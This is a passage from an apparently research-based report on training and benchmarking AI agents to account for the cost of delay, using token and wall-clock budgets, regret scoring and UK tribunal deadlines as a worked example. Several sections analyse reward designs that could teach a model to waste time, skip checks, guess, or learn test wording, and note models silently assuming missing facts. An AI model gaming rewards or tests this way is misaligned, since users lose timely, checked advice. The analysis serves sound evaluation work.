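An agent can find out how delay harms its user and still ignore that harm. Several groups have tried to change this through training, but most taught a model to finish within a stated limit, which is easier than teaching it to judge whether more time is worth taking.

### What ordinary training rewards

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, and one hypothesis is that this text mostly recommends acting and seldom says that it is too late. For example, a guide to unfair dismissal claims explains how to file one, but its writer can't know that a particular reader lost their job four months ago and may have missed the deadline. A model that imitates such guides would explain how to file without asking whether the reader still can. This is only a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how often training text says that it is too late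 to act.

We have better evidence about a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on correctness, a correct answer that takes an hour gets the same score as one that takes a minute.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Engagement Process* with a toy agent that could think in five ways, from quick and rough to slow and accurate. They trained one version in a world that paused while it thought. When they let time pass during its thinking, it chose the slowest method 94% of the time and missed the deadline in 79% of its attempts. A version trained with time passing chose the slowest method 21% of the time and never missed a deadline. This result follows almost directly from the design of the task, so it doesn't show how badly language models are affected.

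They also trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on maths problems that came with a budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and an instruction about urgency. One version received a reward of 1 for any correct answer, and another received it only for correct answers within the budget.

| Reward used in training | Correct, 1,000-token budget | Correct and within 1,000 tokens | Average tokens, 1,000-token budget | Average tokens, 8,000-token budget |
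|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.7% | 0% | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Correct answer | 78.6% | 28.4% | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Correct answer within budget | 76.5% | 73.3% | 421 | 1,409 |

The budget reward lowered accuracy by only about two points. The model wrote more than three times as much under the larger budget, so it had not simply learned to be brief.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports similar evidence from a model that can start using tools while a user is still speaking. The model started early in 61% of one group of requests when trained with a specific reward for doing so, and in 21% without that reward. Overall accuracy was 80% either way, so a reward for accuracy alone would not have favored saving the user time.

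### Wall-clock budgets

A token budget leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets limits in seconds instead. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate examples of larger models working under time limits, then used reinforcement learning. The timer ran at varying speeds during training, so the model had to read it instead of estimating time from its own pace.

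If an answer takes time t and the limit is T, the reward for maths and science questions is

R = 0 if the answer is late,

R = 0.1 if it is on time but wrong,

R = 0.6 + 0.4 × sin(πt / 2T) if it is on time and correct.

The last term rewards the model for using more of its time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, a correct answer earns 0.66 after 6 seconds and 0.995 after 54, so a model that already has the answer gets a higher reward by waiting. That is harmless if the user loses nothing before the deadline, but wrong if losses grow with delay, as with a leak or a falling price. The trained model, TimelyLM-8B, didn't always wait. In one published example, it answered a geometry question after 1.36 of its 5.31 seconds.

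*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) uses a reward closer to the stopping rule. It trains a small program to watch a conversation or an agent's work and raise an alert if it expects a failure. The total penalty after t turns is

(1 − α) × t / T + α × (1 if the decision is wrong, otherwise 0),

where T is the maximum number of turns and α sets the importance of accuracy. If α is 0.8 and T is 20, each turn of waiting costs 0.01 and a mistake costs 0.8. Waiting one more turn is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 1.25 percentage points.

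Ma and colleagues tested whether their model could adapt to a time limit of three-quarters of what it normally needs. The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived on time for problems from a maths competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and easier maths problems (MATH).

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
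| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then rewards without a time limit | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then rewards with a time limit | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Further training without a time limit undid much of it, which supports the concern about rewarding correctness alone. The time-based reward added nothing on MATH and only a few points on the other two. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, on which the gain would be two questions.

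TimelyLM-8B improved much more on text-based games and machine learning tasks. Its average score in the game Zork rose from 2.3 to 27.5, and its accuracy at identifying plant species from leaf data rose from 32% to 94%. But the training set included all four test games, and reinforcement learning used the same four machine learning tasks, so these gains could come from practice on the test material.

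Extra time also made little difference to the machine learning results, which usually depended on the model's first few attempts. On such tasks, a bonus for using the whole budget rewards the model for wasting time.

### Learning how long to plan

Muppidi and colleagues neither rewarded nor penalised their Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake agents for using time.

1. They train a planner that can either choose a move almost instantly or search ahead for a better one. They then stop changing it.
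2. At each decision, a small second network, the gate, receives the state of the game and the planner's estimate of how well it is going. It chooses a number of frames, k, from one to four.
3. The agent makes quick moves for k − 1 frames while the search runs.
4. In frame k, the agent plays the move that the search found, and the gate chooses again.
5. Over many games, the training makes choices of k that led to higher scores more likely.

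The training maximises the same discounted total of game rewards as their equation for real-time decisions, so a long search lowers the total only if something goes wrong in the game during the search, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man.

The gate beat the best fixed value of k in all three games, by 10% in Pac-Man, 65% in Tetris and 11% in Snake. Every fixed setting used the same average computation per frame, so the gain came from using it at better moments. In Pac-Man, the gate reacted quickly when a ghost was near and planned for longer when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it moved at once on nearly empty boards and planned more on crowded ones. AgileThinker's designers, by contrast, fixed its division of time in advance.

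The gates still worked without retraining when Muppidi and colleagues ran the game and the planner on separate processors. However, the game was the same one used in training, and none of the agents was a language model. Training a language-model agent this way would require a simulator that realistically models how leaks spread and legal claims expire, because the agent would learn the cost of delay only from the resulting losses.

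### Learning from people's preferences

Reminders and detailed rules in the prompt did little to help most models judge when information was out of date. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained five small models on people's choices between answering directly and checking again. For each pair of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the training reduces

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] − δ ).

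π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a number between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

The margin δ depends on how strongly people agreed. They rated each case from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (check again), and δ is the distance between their average rating and 1.5. If everyone chose 3, δ is 1.5 and the model has to separate the two responses clearly. If opinion was evenly divided, δ is close to 0.

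Cheng and colleagues trained the five models on 50 kinds of situation and tested them on 26 others, including train delays and hotel bookings. All of them improved greatly, so they had not just memorised the right choice for each situation. But the gaps between messages came from the same few ranges in training and testing, centred on values such as three minutes, three hours and three days, so a model could do fairly well by learning a rough cut-off, such as always checking again after a day.

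### Paying for another search or test

Checking again is one example of a more general decision, whether another tool call is worth its cost. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, reduce the reward each time an agent gathers information. In a task where the agent has to read a data file in an unknown format, the reward is

R = a^U × b^C × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0),

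where U is the number of tests, C is the number of times the agent runs its code, and a and b are the shares of the reward that remain after each test and each run. This has the same form as an option that decays exponentially, if every step of a given kind takes the same time.

The stopping rule therefore applies when the agent can either answer a question now or search first. In one of their experiments, a model that always searched was right 58% of the time. If searching cuts the reward for a correct answer to 60% of its original value, it is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right without searching is below about 35% (60% of 58%).

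Qwen3-8B can make this kind of comparison if it is given the probabilities. In a toy problem about finding a prize in one of three boxes, it followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when the prompt included them and in 23% when it didn't. No agent could reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities.

On the file-reading task, including a penalty for each step in the reward was not enough to make the agent respond to the penalties. After reinforcement learning, it always ran a test before trying its code, even when the penalty for trying the code was small. Ding and colleagues then used a second, very small model to predict the file's likely format from its name. With those estimates, the agent began to vary its approach with the penalties, although its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

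Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tried a method that needs no training. Their objective is to

maximise accuracy, subject to cᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every tool i,

where cᵢ is the number of calls to a tool and bᵢ is its cap. A Budget Tracker tells the agent after each call how many it has left. With a cap of ten searches and ten page views, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on difficult web research questions from 10.3% to 12.8%. It also raised the average cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, so the agent had used more of its allowance.

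Their larger system, BATS, uses the remaining budget to decide whether to keep pursuing a lead or try another, and stops when it reaches the cap on any tool. Like the reward in Timely Machine, it treats the budget as something to use well, with no benefit from finishing early. The cap also counts a one-second search the same as a one-minute search, so it can't represent the cost of delay to a user.

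### Checked deadline rules as a reward

For legal deadlines, a program could check a model's work during training. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose that a language model translate statutes into a formal programming language. A separate checker would then score the translation:

R = full marks if the program is well formed and passes its tests,

R = partial credit if it is well formed but fails the tests,

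R = 0 if it is not well formed.

One of their examples is the German law on calculating deadlines. Suppose a one-month period starts with an event on 31 January 2026. February has no 31st, so the period ends on its last day, the 28th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March.

The checker can prove that the program never sets a deadline before the event that starts the period. But a program that wrongly counted two months would also pass that check and earn full marks unless a worked example in the tests caught the mistake. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that a program may encode the wrong rule, yet argue that a model cannot game the reward because the checker accepts only what it can certify. This keeps out invalid programs, but a valid program that encodes the wrong law can still be accepted.

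They have not tested the proposal against other systems. If it worked, it would produce more reliable date engines, like the one for UK tribunal deadlines. A model would need further training to learn to ask when a dismissal letter arrived, or to put the deadline at the start of its answer.

### Training compared with tools

The London worker's agent could get the date from a clock, the end of the limitation period from a date engine, and the number of days left from a countdown. It would still have to judge that notifying Acas should come before research on the merits.

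A model with access to a clock can still miss its deadline. In tests by Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every AIME question but finished only a third of them within the shortened limit. Qwen3-14B rarely checked the timer, despite instructions to monitor the time. TimelyLM-8B checked the timer on every question and finished 53% on time.

Developers can also change when an agent receives information. Li and colleagues simulated an assistant that wrote a long document while urgent emails arrived. It missed the deadlines for 53% of the emails when it saw new ones only after finishing a section or the whole document, 44% when it checked at fixed intervals, and 31% when each email could interrupt it. Allowing interruptions barely lowered its score on the document and required no training.

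Tools are also easier to keep up to date. When the UK's tribunal limits changed in October 2026, a developer could have edited one rule in a date engine, while a model trained on the old limit might have kept using it. It is probably best to leave dates and elapsed time to tools and train the model to weigh them. The file-reading experiment supports this, since the agent adapted to costs only once it had estimates from another program.

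### Risks of training for speed

A model that practises only on urgent tasks may learn to treat every task as urgent. Ma and colleagues instruct the model to treat time as its "most critical resource", whatever the task. In the hiring negotiations, a remark about urgency led agents to settle more often, even though it didn't include the time remaining. If training rewarded that response, a website could exploit it with a false countdown. Training should therefore include cases where a message sounds urgent but waiting does no harm.

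Time pressure can also teach a model to skip checks. In their machine learning tasks, Ma and colleagues instruct the model to avoid cross-validation, a standard way of checking whether a predictive model works on new data. For maths and science questions, they give a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer on time and nothing for a late one, so a model running out of time does better by guessing. Guessing may be sensible in an exam, but a confident guess about a limitation period could lose someone their legal claim.

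Suppose an agent is 90% sure of an answer. A check would make it 98% sure but has a 15% chance of making the answer late. If a correct, on-time answer scores 1 and a wrong or late one scores 0, the agent averages 0.90 without the check and 0.83 with it. Now suppose the user gains £100 from a correct, on-time answer, loses £300 from a wrong one and loses nothing if the answer is late. The user then gains £60 on average without the check and about £78 with it. A reward that treats wrong and late answers alike would therefore train the agent to skip the check, even though checking is better for this user.

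A third risk is that the model learns the wording of the test. Ma and colleagues used nearly the same instructions in training and testing, including the phrase "strictly enforced time window". A model might learn to hurry when that phrase appears but miss a deadline given only as a date in a letter. Marín's fine-tuning on 200 examples has the same weakness.

### Which results carry over

None of these experiments trained a language model to point out a deadline the user had not mentioned, which is what the London worker needed. The table shows how far each trained skill carried over to new material.

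| Work | Where the trained skill carried over | Where it remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Maths problems with different stated token budgets | Tasks with tools, unstated deadlines |
| Ma and colleagues | Standard maths and science tests | Machine learning tasks outside the training set |
| Muppidi and colleagues | Separate processors for the game and the planner | Games the gate had not trained on, language models |
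| Cheng and colleagues | 26 new kinds of situation | Models with more than 8 billion parameters, very different time gaps |
| Ding and colleagues | New files in the same task | Costs that the agent has to discover |

Heydari and Leowald have no training results to include, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a model.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a stricter design. It trains a model on four simulated businesses and uses a fifth to develop the method. The researchers keep a sixth business sealed until a single final test, in which the model runs it under different instructions from those used in training. A model that had learned only the wording of its training instructions, or the details of particular businesses, would probably do badly on that test.

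## How to build a benchmark for delay cost

To help the London worker, an agent had to know the date, notice the limitation period, estimate what the worker would lose by missing it, and put the advice to notify Acas before any other advice. The table shows how far the main existing tests cover these four abilities. One of these tests, TIMEBench, from *TIME* (Das, 2026), has 77 dialogue scenarios about imminent deadlines, long gaps between messages and other signs that time has passed.

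| Test | Keeps track of time | Notices an unmentioned window | Estimates delay cost | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| TicToc, Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Returning users, Su and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| TIMEBench, Das | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| LexKairos, Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
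| Tribunal deadlines, Zhyrko and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hiring negotiation, Sehgal and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Realtime-Bench, Tang and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Health cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Partly |

No test covers the second or third ability well. In the tests by Su and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, the user doesn't mention the window, but the conversation already contains a dated booking or an old search result. Neither test requires the agent to work out from the facts that a legal deadline is running.

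The medical cases come closest to measuring a model's estimate of delay cost. But an answer such as "within 24 to 48 hours" doesn't show how much harm the model would expect from a three-day wait. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compare nine evaluations, including their own, on six features, which don't include unmentioned time windows or delay cost.

### Change only the date

If only the date on which the user asks changes between versions of an item, any correct change in the answer must come from the passage of time. The model's answer about whether the user can still act in time should change once, on the day after the deadline. A model that changes its answer several times, or on the wrong day, isn't accounting for the deadline correctly.

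Changing the date of an event inside a document is harder. Zhyrko and colleagues first changed only the dismissal date in each judgment, which then contradicted related dates, such as that of a dismissal letter sent the day before. They then moved the earlier events as a group and rejected any text that still referred to the original date. One model's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.6%, so the faulty texts had probably caused some of its errors. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the conversation identical and changing only the date on the agent's clock.

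Many of the dates should fall close to the deadline. If a claim is 61 days late, a model that miscalculates the deadline by a day will still call it late. In one set of 14 answers from Zhyrko and colleagues' system, 12 had the right verdict but only 9 had the right number of days.

### Unmentioned deadlines and reasons to wait

Some items should ask only about the merits of a claim, because users may not know that a deadline exists. Others should leave out the date of the dismissal and have a simulated user supply it if the agent asks. In a small study for *LexPilot*, 16 students read about a real case for two minutes and then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. Law students included 87% of the key details, compared with 68% for students without legal training. Models may not ask for missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which models silently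 assumed the missing facts and answered anyway 41% of the time.

Each of these items needs a matching item with no deadline. Otherwise, an agent that adds "time limits may apply" to every answer would pass. A benchmark could also test whether an agent mentions a deadline as it approaches. It could represent a period of silence with a message that contains only a timestamp, as Das does.

The window for acting should still be open in half the cases and closed in the other half, because some models always answer that there is still time. The benchmark also needs cases in which waiting is right, or an agent that always recommends acting quickly will get a perfect score.

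The length of the right wait should vary too. *Learning to Wait* (2025) scores agents that start a job and have to check when it has finished:

score = number of checks × e^((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true),

where T_true is when the job finishes and T_confirm is when the agent finds out. The best possible score is 1, and higher scores are worse. GPT-5.1 scored well by always waiting 60 seconds, which happened to be just longer than the slowest job, at about 55 seconds. For a 55-second job, that habit scores 1.1. For a 10-second job, it would score 148, so a wider range of jobs would have exposed it.

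### Controls, timing and human comparisons

An agent can fail an item because it can't do the underlying task, so the benchmark should include a version without time pressure, as the hiring negotiation did with turn limits. Su and colleagues also asked simple date questions. Four of their five models got at least 69 of 70 right. The fifth got only 1 of 14 right when asked to recognise that a date had passed, so its bad advice in the main test may reflect this more basic problem.

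Varying the time cue helps to show which step fails. The agent might have only a clock to check, the date in the message, or a note saying that the appointment has passed. In 123 matched cases, Su and colleagues found that 73 answers treated a past appointment as upcoming when the agent had only the clock, and none did when it had the note. The models could give suitable advice when they didn't have to compare the times themselves. Other versions of the test should change the wording and answer format, and some should say "urgent" when it is clear from the facts given that waiting is harmless.

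The benchmark should also record how long each answer really takes, using a timer that the agent can't alter. The timer's starting point matters. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated laboratory decisions to accept or reject a sample. In one experiment, the test software typically took 4.6 seconds to prepare and send each request. When the deadline was 2.1 seconds after the measurement, this delay alone made at least 96.5% of the answers late.

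Other users' requests can have a similar effect. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small model on one processor from 8 to 56, the share of its reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1%. A benchmark run on an idle server would not measure this effect.

Finally, people should try the same items as the agents, since the hiring negotiation had no human comparison. For a legal item, one group could be members of the public with a search engine and another employment advisers. A third group should read the agents' replies and say what they would do next, because the harm depends on what the user does.

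### Scoring by regret

Regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. Let V(a, t) be the expected value of taking action a at time t, according to a delay-cost curve that the benchmark publishes. If the user asks at time t₀ and, after reading the reply, takes action b at time t₁, then

regret = max over a and t ≥ t₀ of V(a, t) − V(b, t₁).

The best time can be later than t₀, so the score doesn't automatically favour haste. If users might respond to a reply in several ways, the second term is an average over those responses. The values should be based on what was knowable at the time, so that bad advice doesn't score well by luck.

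Accuracy counts every mistake equally, while regret weights each one by what it costs. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove this for a program that goes down a ranked list of tools and decides, after each one, whether to stop or add another:

regret = Σ |Δₜ| × (1 if decision t is wrong, otherwise 0),

where Δₜ is the difference in value between stopping at step t and the best way of continuing. A program can make many mistakes where Δₜ is small and still do better than one that makes a single mistake where it is large.

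Reporting accuracy and speed as separate averages can overstate the value a model delivers by the deadline. Suppose a model's answers improve on the default action by 0.2 on average, and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying the two gives an estimated average gain of 0.1. But if the answers that arrive in time gain 0.05 and the late ones would have gained 0.35, the real average gain is 0.025. Barazandeh and colleagues found this pattern with a 2.1-second deadline. The model tended to be slow on the decisions where its answer was worth most, so multiplying the separate averages predicted about twice the value that its reasoned answers delivered.

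The benchmark therefore has to score what happens when an answer is late. In the laboratory, the system rejected the sample. A worker's legal claim usually lapses if no one acts in time.

### A dismissal claim on days 10, 80 and 95

Suppose the item reads: "I was dismissed without notice on 11 May 2026 after three years. They say I falsified a timesheet, but my manager had approved it. My internal appeal hasn't been heard yet. Is my unfair dismissal claim strong?"

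The old limit of three months less a day applies, so the worker must notify Acas by Monday 10 August, 91 days after the dismissal. The agent receives the same message on day 10 (21 May), day 80 (30 July) or day 95 (14 August).

On day 10, the ideal reply assesses the merits, gives the deadline of 10 August, and explains that the internal appeal doesn't extend it. It advises the worker to notify Acas at least a week before then and to use the time to collect evidence, such as the manager's approval.

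On day 80, the ideal reply opens with the deadline, which is 11 days away, and tells the worker to notify Acas today. Notifying Acas leaves time to prepare the claim properly, so the reply can discuss the merits afterwards.

On day 95, the ideal reply says that the limit appears to have passed four days ago. It checks the dates and whether the worker has already contacted Acas. It then explains that a judge can accept a late claim but rarely does, and that the worker should notify Acas and file as soon as possible, with an explanation for the delay.

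To calculate regret, the item needs stated assumptions. These are invented for illustration:

- A well-prepared claim has an even chance of winning £12,000, so it is worth £6,000. A rushed one leaves out an argument that is hard to add later, which lowers the chance to 45% and the value to £5,400.
- A judge would admit one late claim in 20 if the worker acts on day 95, and one in 100 if the worker acts much later. Acting on day 95 means filing a rushed claim, which is worth £270. A much later claim is worth £60.
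- A worker who gets no warning has a 60% chance of notifying Acas in time from day 10, but only a 10% chance from day 80. Those who miss the deadline act much later.
- A worker who gets a specific date notifies Acas a week before it.

| Reply | Regret, day 10 | Regret, day 80 | Regret, day 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reply for that day | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Good analysis of the merits, no time limit | £2,376 | £5,346 | £210 |
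| Good analysis, but gives the new six-month limit | £5,940 | £5,940 | £210 |
| "File as fast as you can with whatever you have" | £600 | £600 | £0 |
| "The time limit has passed, so drop it" | £6,000 | £6,000 | £270 |

For example, a worker who asks on day 80 and gets no warning has a 10% chance of a claim worth £6,000 and a 90% chance of one worth £60. The expected value is £654, which is £5,346 less than with the ideal reply.

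Suppose two agents each get two of the three dates right. One urges unnecessary haste on day 10, and the other leaves out the time limit on day 80. Both are 67% accurate, but the first has an average regret of £200 and the second £1,782. An agent that urges haste on all three dates averages £400, so it doesn't get a perfect score.

### Who sets the curve

The results depend on the assumptions. For example, if 90% of workers would find out about the limit on their own after day 10, an answer that omits it would cost £594, slightly less than one that urges haste. A benchmark should therefore publish the curve it assumes, score the answers under several plausible curves, and report whether the ranking of agents changes, in which case there is no clear winner.

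Different people can supply different parts of the curve. Lawyers can estimate how often judges admit late claims, and researchers can measure how many readers act after a given reply. The user is the best judge of how much the money matters or how stressful a hearing would be. None of these estimates covers the costs to other people the advice affects, such as claimants further back in the queue, so the benchmark's designers have to decide whether to count those costs and state their decision.

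Measuring regret in pounds also gives more weight to people with larger claims. On day 95, a worker who is told to drop the claim loses only £270, but that is everything the claim was still worth. Dividing regret by the value of the best action would show this as a 100% loss. But it would also treat the loss of a £5 voucher like the loss of a £6,000 claim, so it makes sense to report both measures.

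Another decision is whether to show the agent the curve. If the agent sees it, the item tests whether the agent acts on a known cost. If not, the agent also has to estimate the cost. Comparing the regret between the two versions would measure the third ability, which existing tests barely cover.

The curve's shape affects what counts as good behaviour. *When Evidence is Sparse* proves that when each unit of delay adds a fixed penalty, giving that penalty more weight never makes an ideal decision-maker stop later. This doesn't hold for every curve. In Protos, where delay reduced the value of treatment by a percentage, faster decay sometimes justified more thought. For such curves, the benchmark has to calculate the best stopping time instead of assuming that it gets earlier as decay speeds up.

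### Disputed starting dates

Lawyers sometimes disagree about which event started the period. Leaving these cases out would make the benchmark easier than real legal work, but accepting only one date as correct would penalise agents for another reasonable reading of the law.

A benchmark can keep cases with disputed deadlines by scoring replies on regret. Suppose the employer dismissed the worker in a phone call on 11 May, but the worker argues that the dismissal took effect when a letter arrived on 18 May. The deadline is then either 10 or 17 August. If a tribunal is equally likely to choose either date, notifying Acas by 10 August preserves the full £6,000, while waiting until 14 August costs about £2,900 on average. A reply that gives both dates and advises acting by the earlier one has zero regret, so the benchmark can score it without settling the dispute.

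The best reply changes after the earlier date has passed. On 14 August the worker still has an even chance of being in time, so an agent that says it is too late to claim makes an expensive mistake.

### Reasoning and final advice

The main score should depend only on the advice the user receives. According to Su and colleagues, TIMEBench gives credit for awareness of time in either the reasoning or the final reply. A model could therefore earn credit for recognizing in its reasoning that an appointment has passed, even if it then tells the user to prepare for it.

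The reasoning still helps find the cause of an error. If a model identifies the deadline in its reasoning but leaves it out of the reply, its developers need to change how it writes advice. If it never identifies the deadline, they need to improve its legal knowledge or the questions it asks. But this comparison works only for models that show their reasoning, and one of the five that Su and colleagues tested did not.

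Graders need precise rules for the advice as well. For the day-80 item, a reply should get full credit only if it gives the right date, says what to do by then, and puts both where the worker will see them. It shouldn't get credit for caution alone. Regret penalises a needless refusal because a worker who gets no date may miss the deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz's scoring method also penalises needless refusals.

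A second model can do much of this grading if it isn't told which version of the item it is reading. Su and colleagues had two such judges decide whether each answer treated the appointment as upcoming, and the judges agreed on 366 of 379 answers. People should still check a sample, because two models can make the same mistake.

### When the law changes

An answer key for legal deadlines can go out of date. The UK limit changed on 1 October 2026, so a worker dismissed on 30 September has until 29 December to notify Acas, while one dismissed on 1 October has until 31 March 2027. A series of items that moves the dismissal across 1 October tests both whether the model knows which law applies and whether it can calculate the deadline. Both are worth testing, but in separate series, because otherwise a wrong answer will be hard to interpret.

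Each item should therefore record the facts, the date of the question, the country and the version of the law, and a program should calculate the answer from them. It must also include the counting rule. A three-month period from 11 May ends on 10 August in the UK, but on 11 August under the German rule described by Heydari and Leowald, which starts counting the day after the event. Lawyers should check the program against real rulings, since an error in it would affect every item.

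Calculated answers also make it easier to write enough items. Li and colleagues began with 22,752 cases and, after filtering and expert review, had 109 questions on limitation periods. A program can turn one checked case into dozens of versions with different dates, though the benchmark would then need to average results by case.

Old items stay valid if they state the date on which the user asks, but web search can still return outdated pages. Rawlinson (2026), in *Employment Tribunal time limits extended to six months*, wrote in April that most claims "must currently" meet the three-month limit, and Brightmine's *Extension of time limits for bringing employment tribunal claims* describes the six-month limit as due to take effect. An agent that reads either page after the change could give the wrong deadline. Saving a fixed set of search results for each item would show every agent the same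 pages, including some that are out of date.

Some changes to the law affect how much a claim is worth or who can bring one without changing the deadline. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) reports that on 1 January 2027 the cap on compensation, the lower of 52 weeks' pay or £123,543, ends and the qualifying period falls from two years to six months. A highly paid worker's claim could then be worth more, and a worker with one year's service could newly have a claim. For items about dismissals after that date, the delay-cost curve would need new values even if every deadline in the answer key were still right.
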